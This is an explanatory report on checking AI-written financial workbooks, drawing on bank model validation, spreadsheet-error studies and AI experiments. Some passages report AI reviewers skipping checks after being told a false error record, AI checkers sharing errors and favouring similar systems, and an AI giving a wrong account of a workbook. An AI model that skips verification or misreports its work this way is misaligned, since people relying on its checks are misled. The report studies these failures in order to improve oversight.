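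Banks rarely publish how many hours a validation takes or how many models are waiting for one, so the cost of the whole system is hard to estimate. A hypothetical calculation can still show why materiality matters. Suppose validating the credit model takes 400 hours at $150 an hour, or $60,000. Suppose also that validation has a 5% chance of revealing an error that would cause 3% of borrowers to default instead of the predicted 2%, and that the extra defaults would cost $8 million a year. If a correct model would have prevented all of them, validation is worth an expected $400,000 in the first year.

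If the same model covered only $200 million of loans, validation would take just as long and cost more than its expected benefit of $40,000. On these assumptions, validation breaks even at $300 million of loans. A rule that required the same checks for every model would waste much of the validators' time and could delay their work on the models that matter most.

Some of the best evidence of what outside checks can find comes from the European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models, which ran from 2016 to 2021. Large banks use these models to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total that determines their capital requirements, rose by about €275 billion. If banks have to hold capital equal to 10% of this total, they would need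 an extra €27.5 billion.

The banks had already validated these models, and supervisors had approved them. The review therefore shows that determined outsiders can find important problems that earlier checks missed or tolerated. Banks have a reason to be lenient, since a model that understates risk lets them hold less capital. But a shortcoming can be a missing document as well as a wrong number, so the count of 5,000 doesn't show how many numbers were wrong. Higher capital requirements don't prove that the models became more accurate either, since supervisors may simply have insisted on more cautious assumptions.

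Validation may also turn into paperwork. JPMorgan's internal model reviewers approved its faulty value-at-risk model after SR 11-7 came out. If a bank validates models mainly to satisfy examiners, its staff could complete every required document without changing any model.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a better sign of influence, which is how often validation has led a bank to change a model or the way it uses one. If validation never leads to changes, the models may be excellent or the validators may be missing errors. The bank could find out which by planting errors in a few models before validation.

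None of this shows how many losses validation prevents. McLemore and Mihov's result for banks with stronger risk managers is only indirect evidence, because they measured risk management as a whole. SR 26-2 may make better research possible, because some banks will probably stop their annual reviews while others continue. Researchers would need outside inspectors to check a random sample of models from both groups and compare how many errors remain. Comparing the errors that each group reports would be misleading, because banks that look harder will find more.

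## Can AI systems do the checking?

If checking takes up much of the time AI saves, people will want to automate the checking too. The factory owner could have an AI system read her forecast and look for errors. She could also have a second AI system build its own forecast from the same request, and then she could look into any month where the two forecasts differ. Or she could run an ordinary program that tests fixed rules, such as that each closing balance must equal the opening balance plus receipts minus payments. A test like this is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same result for the same workbook.

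The table gives a rough judgement of what each check can find.

| Error in the forecast | An AI system reads the workbook | A second AI system rebuilds it | A program runs fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments leave out the tax row | May notice | Results differ, unless both leave it out | Finds it if a test compares the total with all the payment rows |
| Formulas contain typed-in sales figures | May notice | Misses it if the figures are right | Finds it by changing the sales and seeing whether the balances move |
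| The AI system misread the request | May notice if it has the request | Results differ, unless both misread it the same way | Finds it only if the tests are based on a correct reading |
| The request gives the wrong payment terms | May notice if it has the invoices | Misses it | Misses it |

### An AI reviewer with a false record

In October 2026 Lijo tested AI systems as readers, partly to see whether they adjust their checking to the error rate. The drafts were briefs with nine figures each, like those Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote without errors, but Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them, such as one from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines in the companies' filings one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief. Lijo instructed it to count three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each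 missed error.

In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, 30%, it looked up at least one line for every draft, and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of the same 40 drafts, and nine final briefs (22.5%) had a wrong figure. Based on the minutes the instructions assigned to checks and errors, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 to the errors it missed.

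The false record explains most of this. At a 3% error rate, a full check would take 27 minutes and prevent an average loss of only 18 minutes, so the reviewer was right to skip it given the information it had. But the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, when a single lookup would still have been worthwhile. In a separate test, one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

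Lijo also tried telling the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This hardly helped, and seven of the 40 briefs still had a wrong figure. In 26 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified but then didn't look anything up, perhaps because it had no other figure to use. Requiring all nine lookups would have been safer, since reviewers who made them all caught every planted error in the separate test.

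Reviewing good drafts added cost without improving them. Lijo had Haiku draft briefs for Sonnet to review, and compared this with Sonnet writing the briefs alone. Sonnet checked every line of 20 Haiku drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write alone and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let an error through. The 2.2 figure doesn't measure the cost of adding a review to the same draft, because different models wrote the drafts. The experiment would have cost less than $10 at list prices, so a company could easily afford to double its AI costs if that saved an accountant an hour.

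The experiment was small, with one reviewer system and only 12 faulty drafts in each version of the main test, and the errors were planted. It tested the copying of figures, where the right answer is printed in a filing, whereas no document contains next year's closing balances. The results are therefore more relevant to checking the forecast's inputs against invoices than to checking its formulas.

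### Why reviewers need the sources

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how much an AI system's accuracy in checking claims depends on having a source. Three small AI systems judged short factual claims, half of which had a number changed. Without a source, the majority accepted 43% of the false claims and rejected 42% of the true ones. With a trusted reference text, the same systems accepted every true claim and no false ones.

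False rejections add to checking time. If an AI reader wrongly flagged 42 of every 100 correct figures in a workbook, the accountant would have to look into all 42. Current AI systems would probably do better without sources than these older ones. The test with sources was also easy, because the reference directly contradicted each changed number.

References must also be relevant. When a simple search program chose the reference texts for a set of scientific claims, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

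A reference can make some errors harder to catch. The majority accepted 1% of self-contradictory claims without a reference and 14% with one. The instructions were to judge whether the claim matched the reference, which may have drawn attention away from the contradiction. An AI reader should therefore check a workbook's internal logic separately from its inputs.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

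Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini and his co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same errors. Using several AI reviewers may therefore not catch more errors.

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

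*m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

If two checkers each miss 40% of errors, both will miss 16% of errors when their misses are unrelated, about 26% when their misses have a correlation of 0.4, and 40% when they always miss the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI systems from seven companies. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers that a panel of *k* is worth:

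*k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2*

At this correlation, an unlimited number of reviewers would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. When all nine reviewers agreed, they were right 91% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences too, so the correlation could be lower for arithmetic.

The correlation may be higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in three AI systems' forecasts, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically between human forecasters' errors. By the same formula, the three AI forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people's would be worth roughly two. If three AI systems agree about next year's sales, that should reassure the factory owner only a little.

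### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

The best-known experiment on this problem used human programmers. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and then using the answer most of the programs gave. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

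Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders, and more than one programmer forgot the second. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They also cautioned that using several versions can still be useful, though it is less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

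The experiment also shows how many errors an automatic comparison can find. Knight and Leveson compared each program's answers with those of a trusted version on a million inputs and found 45 faults that the programmers had missed. One fault made a program fail on only 607 of those inputs, and 200 random tests have an 89% chance of missing a fault that rare.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs used the same invalid shortcut to find the smallest circle around three points, even when different companies' AI systems had written them in different programming languages.

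Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting can't correct a shortcut that two of the three programs share, and almost a third of the groups failed on some inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits from voting on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 90%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all three came from the same AI system, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The best AI system alone was slightly more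 reliable than any pair of systems voting.

### Which AI system should check which?

It is unclear whether AI systems' mistakes become more alike as the systems improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 AI systems on multiple-choice questions. When two systems were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate systems agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as AI systems become more capable. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of programs written by stronger systems overlapped less with other systems' failures. The findings may differ because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

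Disagreement among AI systems can show a person which answers to check, even when a majority vote doesn't help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 AI systems answered 84% of legal questions correctly, while the best single system answered 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a lawyer had correctly settled every question on which the systems disagreed, at most 1.6% of the answers would have been wrong, though she might have had to settle a great many questions. The factory owner could likewise compare a second forecast with the first to see where she should look.

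The second system should preferably come from another company. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 AI systems check answers to problems in mathematics, logic and other subjects. Checking helped most when the checker and the system that wrote the answer came from different families of AI systems, and least when a system checked its own answers. Stronger systems were more likely than weaker ones to approve their own wrong answers. Lijo's drafter and reviewer were both Claude systems, but this probably mattered little because the reviewer could compare each figure with a filing.

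AI judges also tend to give higher scores to systems similar to themselves, according to *Great Models Think Alike*. This bias seems to depend on the question. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether AI systems resist corrections to their own drafts when a program can confirm the correction, and found little or no bias of this kind. An AI reader may therefore be more reliable when the accountant asks whether the total includes the tax row than when she asks whether the workbook is good.

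### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Fixed tests avoid some of these problems, because a tidy layout or a false track record doesn't affect a program that adds up the payment rows. But someone has to choose the tests, and if the AI system that misread the request also writes them, the workbook may pass them all despite the error.

A test also covers only the inputs it tries, but a machine-checked proof can cover all possible inputs. Suppose the accountant wants to know that total payments always equal the sum of wages, rent, materials and tax. An AI system could write a proof of this in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker would confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. The accountant doesn't have to trust the AI system or read its proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. She only has to read the statement that was proved and check that the formal version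 matches the workbook.

This could save a lot of time on a workbook with thousands of different formulas. It could also catch errors like the one at JPMorgan. If the statement being proved were that the formula divides by the average of two rates, there could be no valid proof for a formula that divides by their sum.

But a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. If the accountant's list of payments leaves out tax, the checker will still accept a proof that the listed payments add up to the total. GPT-6 Astra tested that an average lies between the lowest and highest of the same numbers. That would be easy to prove, but the proof wouldn't show whether the forecast is reasonable. A proof also can't establish that customers will pay on time.

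### The checking that people still have to do

Computers can do most of the work of comparing figures with documents, confirming that formulas are exact copies and recalculating totals. Suppose the accountant spends two hours of her three-hour check tracing formulas and one hour on the request, the inputs and the assumptions. If tests and a second AI-built forecast replace the tracing, and she spends 20 minutes looking into disagreements, her check takes 80 minutes. With a five-minute draft, a forecast that takes six hours by hand would take 85 minutes, which is about four times as fast. With the full check, it would be less than twice as fast.

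However, Poeltl and colleagues found that most errors by the best AI systems come from misread instructions or poor judgement. Tracing formulas can easily miss these errors. A second AI system might expose some of them by reading the request differently. The experiments on shared mistakes suggest that it would also repeat many of them, but those experiments used quizzes and short programs, so the share of repeated errors could be quite different for workbooks.

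The request can also be wrong. The factory owner asked for the balance at the end of each month. If she pays wages on the 15th and her customers pay her on the 30th, she could run out of money mid-month and still have plenty at the end. The workbook would miss this even if every formula were correct, two AI systems agreed on every balance, and a proof checker accepted the whole workbook. An AI reader might point out the problem if she asked what her request had overlooked, but she would still have to find out when her customers actually pay and decide whether she needs a weekly forecast instead.

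## What oversight should an AI-written model get?

Neither the bank rules nor ICAEW's checklist for AI-built financial models sets out a full procedure for overseeing an AI-written workbook. US bank regulators leave simple arithmetic out of their guidance, and ICAEW lists what to look for in a finished model without saying who should look or for how long. We can fill the gap by combining their advice with research on spreadsheet errors and AI systems. The table's middle column summarises the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, and the last column extends it by analogy.

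| Step | SR 26-2, for banks | Extension to AI-written workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the model and its owner | Banks commonly keep an inventory and assign clear responsibilities | Keep the request and the name of the AI system too |
| 2. Grade it by materiality | Purpose and exposure determine materiality | Grade simple arithmetic as well |
| 3. Write down its purpose, assumptions and expected results | Development starts with a clear statement of purpose | Write the expected results before the AI system drafts anything |
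| 4. Require a structure that people can check | Adequate documentation | Separate inputs, visible formulas, sources and a version history |
| 5. Test it | More rigorous tests for complex and important models | Compare it with the request, and break its built-in checks to see if they work |
| 6. Rebuild the key outputs | Comparison with other models, where practical | Start from the source data, without looking at the workbook |
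| 7. Have someone else challenge it | Experts with enough independence and standing | Whoever directed the AI system doesn't count as independent |
| 8. Limit its use until then | Limits or closer monitoring if use can't wait for validation | The same, for all but the least important workbooks |
| 9. Monitor it and revalidate after changes | Timing depends on the model and on what changed | Treat a complete redraft as a new workbook |

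SR 26-2 is not binding even on large banks, and the extensions are proposals that nobody has tested as a whole.

### Before the AI system starts

Suppose the factory owner is considering a second factory and wants a five-year forecast of its costs, sales and cash. She first records who is responsible for the workbook, which decision it will support, what she asked for and which AI system she used. This takes five minutes, and a reviewer needs the request to check whether the AI system misread it.

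The grade depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how easily she could undo the decision. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) studied 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures and concluded that whether an error became a nuisance or a disaster depended on how critical the spreadsheet was, and rarely on the size of the error. In the 2024 UK general election, for example, a spreadsheet fault led officials in Putney to announce a total that was missing 6,558 votes. Newspapers seldom report errors in unimportant spreadsheets, so these cases can't prove the paper's conclusion.

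A grade applies to one use of a workbook. If the owner makes a rough forecast to see whether an idea is worth pursuing and later shows it to her bank, she should grade it again. People have a reason to choose a low grade, since it means less checking, so in a larger company someone other than the workbook's owner should confirm the grade.

She then writes down the assumptions and roughly what results she expects. She might expect the new factory to need between $300,000 and $500,000 before it covers its own costs, with the lowest balance around month eight. If the draft shows that it needs only $90,000, either she or the workbook is wrong, and she should find out which. She should include the assumptions in the request but probably leave out the expected results, because an AI system that sees them might adjust its forecast to match. Her estimate is useful because AI systems rarely provide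 an outside comparison. Poeltl and colleagues found that even GPT-6 Astra compared its results only with other figures in the same workbook.

A clear structure makes the later steps faster. If the factory's opening date is in one labelled cell, she can postpone the whole plan by changing that cell. Unclear spreadsheets can also mislead the people who receive them. Poeltl and colleagues cite the example of Barclays, which bought 179 more assets than it intended from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 because of an unclear spreadsheet.

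Asking for a good structure doesn't guarantee one. Poeltl and colleagues gave every AI system a short set of house standards, like those firms write for their staff, and the systems still broke some of them. On the ten-year daily forecast, 11 of 14 combinations of AI system and software produced a timeline that people would have to edit by hand to change its dates or length. A company can write its standards once and reuse them, so all four steps together might take about an hour for a new workbook.

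### Testing the draft

The reviewer should start by comparing the workbook with the request, since the strongest AI systems mostly go wrong by misreading instructions or using poor judgement. Some of these errors are too small to catch with a rough estimate. In the daily forecast, the task was to value the company as of 20 July 2027, but the Excel function many people would use gives its value as of 31 December 2026. A modeller who forgets to adjust for the 201-day difference still gets a plausible number.

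ICAEW's checklist is useful for the next stage, reading the workbook itself. It has 13 checks, which fall into two groups:

- **Construction (eight checks).** The workbook has all its core sections, such as assumptions and a summary. It has no unexplained hidden sheets, rows or columns, and no unnecessary links to other files. Inputs look different from outputs. Formulas contain no typed-in numbers, stay the same from period to period and are short enough to read. The built-in checks work in every period.
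- **Plausibility (five checks).** The balance sheet balances without an invented figure. Debt schedules are complete, and debts don't turn negative by mistake. Sales don't exceed what the company can produce. Depreciation is reasonable. No major asset or liability becomes negative without a good reason.

The capacity check is useful for the factory owner because the sales in a forecast can easily exceed what her new factory's machines can make. But none of the 13 checks compares the workbook with the request.

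ICAEW also advises people not to rely on the AI system's own answers. Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute says he has asked an AI system about links to other files and received a wrong answer, followed by an apology when he pointed out the links. Hidden content can do harm even when every number is right. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a spreadsheet with a tab that held the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff. Thorne and Collins put 12 of their 121 cases in this category, 8 of them since 2020.

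The owner then runs three kinds of test to see how the workbook behaves. A reconciliation compares figures that should agree, such as the sum of twelve monthly tax payments and the annual tax bill. An extreme-value test uses unlikely inputs. If she sets sales to zero, for example, customer payments should stop once the last invoices are paid, while rent continues. In a sensitivity test, she changes one input slightly and predicts the effect. If customers pay a month later, cash should fall by about one month's sales.

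AI-written workbooks can fail such tests even when their answers are correct. Only one system answered all 130 questions about the daily forecast correctly, and its workbook breaks when the key inputs change substantially. In another task, Gemini 3.8 Flash divided tax by profit before tax, so a year with zero profit produces an error that spreads to the company's value.

These tests can't replace reading the formulas. Powell and colleagues at first expected to find many errors by changing inputs and watching the outputs, but they found few, and in many workbooks they couldn't tell which numbers were inputs. In their audit of 50 workbooks, maps of copied formulas led to 44% of the separate mistakes, one program's automated tests to 34%, and reading the remaining formulas to 18%. These shares depend partly on the order of the steps, because the auditors read formulas last. About 90% of the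 automated tests' flags pointed to cells without errors, and the tests missed 64% of the wrong cells.

The reviewer should also test the workbook's own checks by introducing an error on purpose. If she changes one closing balance and the summary still shows "OK", the check doesn't work. This test takes a minute and would expose the faulty flags that Poeltl and colleagues found in dozens of workbooks.

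*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a set of test cases for AI systems that help banks validate models. An early version of the set passed all 41 of its own checks despite several serious defects. One defect was that the comparison program never ran the model it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed.

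For important workbooks, someone should also recalculate the key results from the source data. The result may depend on the tool as well as on the method. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that banks validate an investment strategy but not the program that simulates its past returns, even though another program might report a different result.

The person recalculating should compare numbers, not just decisions. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test cases, a faulty credit model puts an applicant who uses exactly 80% of their available credit in the wrong risk group, which understates their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. Both the correct and faulty versions reject the applicant, so comparing decisions would miss the error. Both versions in the test cases also come from the same author and specification, so they could share a mistake. The factory owner's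 accountant should therefore work from quotes, leases and tax rules as well as the owner's request. For the second factory, she might recalculate just the lowest balance and the month it occurs, which could take two or three hours.

### Bringing in someone else

The challenger should be someone who understands both financial models and the business, and who didn't direct the AI system. The person who directed it knows what she meant by the request, so she may read the workbook that way even if her wording was ambiguous. At a small company, the challenger could be an outside accountant or the finance manager of another firm.

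Schnoor also says people can't get AI to build a good financial model unless they already know how to build one. His institute accredits financial modellers, so it benefits if people believe this. The advice also seems too strict for unimportant workbooks. The factory owner can compare a rough forecast with last year's bank statements without training, but she does need someone who knows how to build a model for a loan that could ruin her business.

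The challenger should check the AI system's explanation of its work. In another of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test cases, the developer wrote in the notes that a credit model's predictions were acceptable, but in one group of borrowers 45 defaulted when the model had predicted 20. A reviewer who read only the notes would miss this. For the factory forecast, the challenger might ask why sales grow every year, which costs are missing and what would have to happen for the new factory to fail.

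Until the challenge is over, the owner can use the forecast in ways that don't commit her to anything, such as asking two banks what they might lend, but she shouldn't sign a lease. Waiting takes no working time, but it can delay her if the challenger is busy.

Once the factory opens, she should compare the forecast with her bank balance every month, which takes about fifteen minutes. Any change to the formulas needs a new check, but if the version history shows what changed, the reviewer can check only those formulas and the results that depend on them. It is therefore better to ask the AI system to edit the existing workbook than to generate a new one, because the reviewer can't assume that any formula stayed the same after a complete redraft.

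### One workbook at three grades

Suppose the forecast would take 20 hours to build by hand. The owner could use it to decide whether the idea deserves more thought (low grade), whether to pay $50,000 for an engineering study (middle grade), or whether to borrow $2 million (top grade). The hours in this table are illustrative.

| Working hours | Low grade | Middle grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
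| Specifying (steps 1 to 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparing the workbook with the request and sources | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading the structure and formulas | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Running tests | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rebuilding key outputs | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Challenge by someone else | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **All checking** | **2** | **6** | **14** |
| **Saved, compared with 20 hours by hand** | **17** | **13** | **5** |

The checking times are plausible for workbooks built by people. Powell and colleagues think an effective audit takes 5 to 10 hours, or less if the auditor knows the subject or can talk to the builder. Their auditors needed a median of 25 minutes per sheet.

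At the top grade, a forecast that the accountant built by hand would also need validation before the owner borrowed $2 million. Suppose this takes 10 hours, less than the 14 for the AI-written forecast because the reviewer can ask the accountant why she made her choices. The forecast then takes 30 hours without AI and 15 with it, so AI saves 15 hours. The saving seems to be only 5 hours if validation is counted for the AI-written forecast alone.

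If the company would never have validated the accountant's version, the time saved is 5 hours. But the company also gets a much more carefully checked workbook.

Repairs could matter more than checking. Suppose 55% of AI drafts are wrong, the rate for the hardest tasks in Poeltl and colleagues' test, and the hand-built version needs no repairs. If repairing and rechecking a bad draft takes 7 hours, the average saving falls from 15 hours to about 11. If the accountant instead has to start again by hand and someone has to validate her version, using AI takes 1.5 hours longer on average than building the model by hand from the start.

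The order of the checks can change this result. Comparing the draft with the request and running the tests takes four hours at the top grade. If those four hours exposed every bad draft, the owner could abandon it before spending the other ten hours, and AI would save four hours on average even if every bad draft had to be rebuilt by hand. In practice some bad drafts would get through, so the saving would be smaller.

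### Forty workbooks and one reviewer

AI makes workbooks so quickly that a company may soon have more than its reviewers can handle. Suppose staff produce 40 workbooks a month, and one independent reviewer does all the rebuilding and challenging. She would need 240 hours if every workbook got the top grade, but 32 hours if 30 were low grade, 8 middle and 2 top.

Risk.net's *Model Risk*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, found that model risk teams are getting more AI work without more resources. A third of the banks keep no logs for generative AI models, which would make it hard to tell later which work still needs checking.

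In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a way to track such a backlog in scientific research. Verification debt is the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a piece of work. It arises only when someone uses the unchecked work in a later claim or decision. For example, an unchecked sales forecast creates debt once the loan forecast and the hiring plan depend on it.

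They suggest drawing a map that connects the questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map shows whether a person or an AI system contributed each item, who has to check it and whether they have done so. At certain points, called decision gates, work can continue only if someone has checked the items it depends on or an accountable person has explicitly accepted that some remain unchecked. If an assumption changes, everything that depends on it must be reviewed again.

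This adds to ICAEW's checklist, which deals with only one workbook at a time. A finance team could also use some of the measures Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest for their maps, such as the number of unchecked items, their age and how much depends on them. The team might find, for example, that a $2 million loan depends on a five-month-old forecast nobody has checked.

But a reviewer can't use verification debt to decide how much checking is enough, so the grades are still necessary. The framework is also untested, and a detailed map could take a lot of time to maintain. The factory owner probably only needs a column in her list of workbooks that shows which other workbooks each one uses.

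### Signing without looking

Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that a recorded check may hide a superficial one. A reviewer with forty workbooks and a form to sign could easily tick every box. Writing "not checked, and I accept the risk" is more useful than signing off a file without opening it. To make superficial checks harder to hide, companies can ask reviewers to record what they recalculated, which result surprised them and what changed because of the review. They can also plant a few errors and see how many the reviewers find.

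Reviewers who no longer build models may also lose the skill to judge them, which would add to the shortage of skilled checkers that Catalini and colleagues fear. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend testing whether people can still explain and revise their work without AI.

A simple precaution is to keep building some workbooks by hand. If AI saves 15 hours on each top-grade workbook, building one in ten without it gives up an average of 1.5 hours per workbook, or a tenth of the saving. Junior staff get practice, and the company learns how long the work takes by hand. Recalculating key outputs also gives staff practice if they do it themselves.

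### Proposals for generative AI in banks

Proposals for governing generative AI in banks overlap with these nine steps, but they mostly concern AI systems that keep producing new answers. Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi argues in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* that banks should validate such systems. In a pilot on 100 excerpts from public risk documents, his framework's controls cut the rate of invented output from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and didn't test workbooks, so it provides little evidence about formula errors today.

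According to the consultancy iason, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommends that banks list and monitor the whole process around an AI system, not just the system itself. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* proposes measuring how much the answers change when a request is reworded.

A finished workbook doesn't change unless someone edits it, so it needs less of this monitoring. The proposals are more relevant if a company has an AI system build a new workbook every month from the same request. The company would then rely on the whole process, and a good forecast in May wouldn't guarantee one in June. To test the process, the company could run the request ten times on last month's data and see whether the results agree. ICAEW recommends a simpler check for any workbook, which is to ask again in slightly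 different words and compare the outputs.

### How to audit a claim that AI saves time

Suppose a software company claims that its AI system cuts a 20-hour workbook to ten minutes, a saving of 99%. A customer could test this claim in five steps, most of which follow Lijo's recommendations:

1. Choose the workbooks in advance, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether staff may use AI.
2. Time both workflows from the request until the workbook is fit for use. Log specifying, checking and rework separately.
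3. Have an auditor inspect every finished workbook for the same length of time, without knowing who or what built it. It helps to put them all in the same template first, since the layout could give the answer away.
4. Include drafts that staff abandoned, and the time they spent on them.
5. Report the time saved together with the number of escaped errors in each group.

Suppose 20 hand-built workbooks take an average of 30 hours each, including validation. Another 20 built with AI take 17 hours each, with 1 hour for specifying, 12 for checking and 4 for rework. AI then saves 13 hours per workbook, or 43%. If the auditor finds errors in three of the hand-built workbooks and five of the AI-written ones, AI produces one more faulty workbook for every ten. Those ten workbooks also save 130 hours, so AI breaks even if the extra faulty workbook causes 130 hours of work. But with only 20 workbooks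 in each group, the difference between three and five could easily be chance.

The audit should state which average it uses. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to two hours and shortens a 20-hour task to 12. By the average of the two ratios, work takes 30% longer with AI, but total working time falls by a third. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, because managers usually want to know how many hours they have saved.

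Small audits can detect only large effects. Lijo calculates that METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect a change in working time of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks. A company with 40 workbooks might be able to confirm that AI halves the work, but not that it cuts it by 10%.

Choosing the AI system's best tasks after seeing the results also makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose 80% of an AI system's drafts are right on every kind of task, and testers check ten drafts of each kind. By luck, at least nine of the ten will be right for about 38% of the kinds of task, and the average score on those will be 93%. If the company then uses AI only for those kinds of task, 20% of the drafts will still be wrong. Testers can avoid this by using half the drafts to choose the tasks and the other half to measure reliability.

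Companies often introduce AI together with better templates and automatic tests, and credit AI with the whole improvement. Ahmadi Achachlouei recommends comparing AI with a workflow that has the same templates and tests but no AI. If templates and tests alone would cut the hand-built workbook from 30 hours to 24, AI saves 7 hours, not 13. The same applies to finding errors. In the paper's test cases, a scripted reviewer that repeats what the automatic tests reported finds three of five faults, but none that the tests missed. Ahmadi Achachlouei hasn't yet tested a real AI system this way.

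The saving also has to cover the cost of setting up the AI system. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates how many hours it must save on each job:

*hours needed = (setup cost ÷ number of jobs + other cost per job) ÷ staff cost per hour*

In this example, a bank pays $100,000 to set up the system, $100 per workbook and $150 an hour for staff. It breaks even on 20 workbooks if AI saves 34 hours on each, or on 50 if AI saves 14 hours on each. If AI saves 7 hours per workbook, the bank needs at least 106 workbooks to break even. A small company that pays $2,000 for setup and has the same other costs needs three.

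The factory owner will never build enough workbooks for a trial, but she can record how long she spends specifying, checking and reworking them, and add any errors that turn up later. She will then know if a forecast that seemed to save her two days in January took two days to correct in March.
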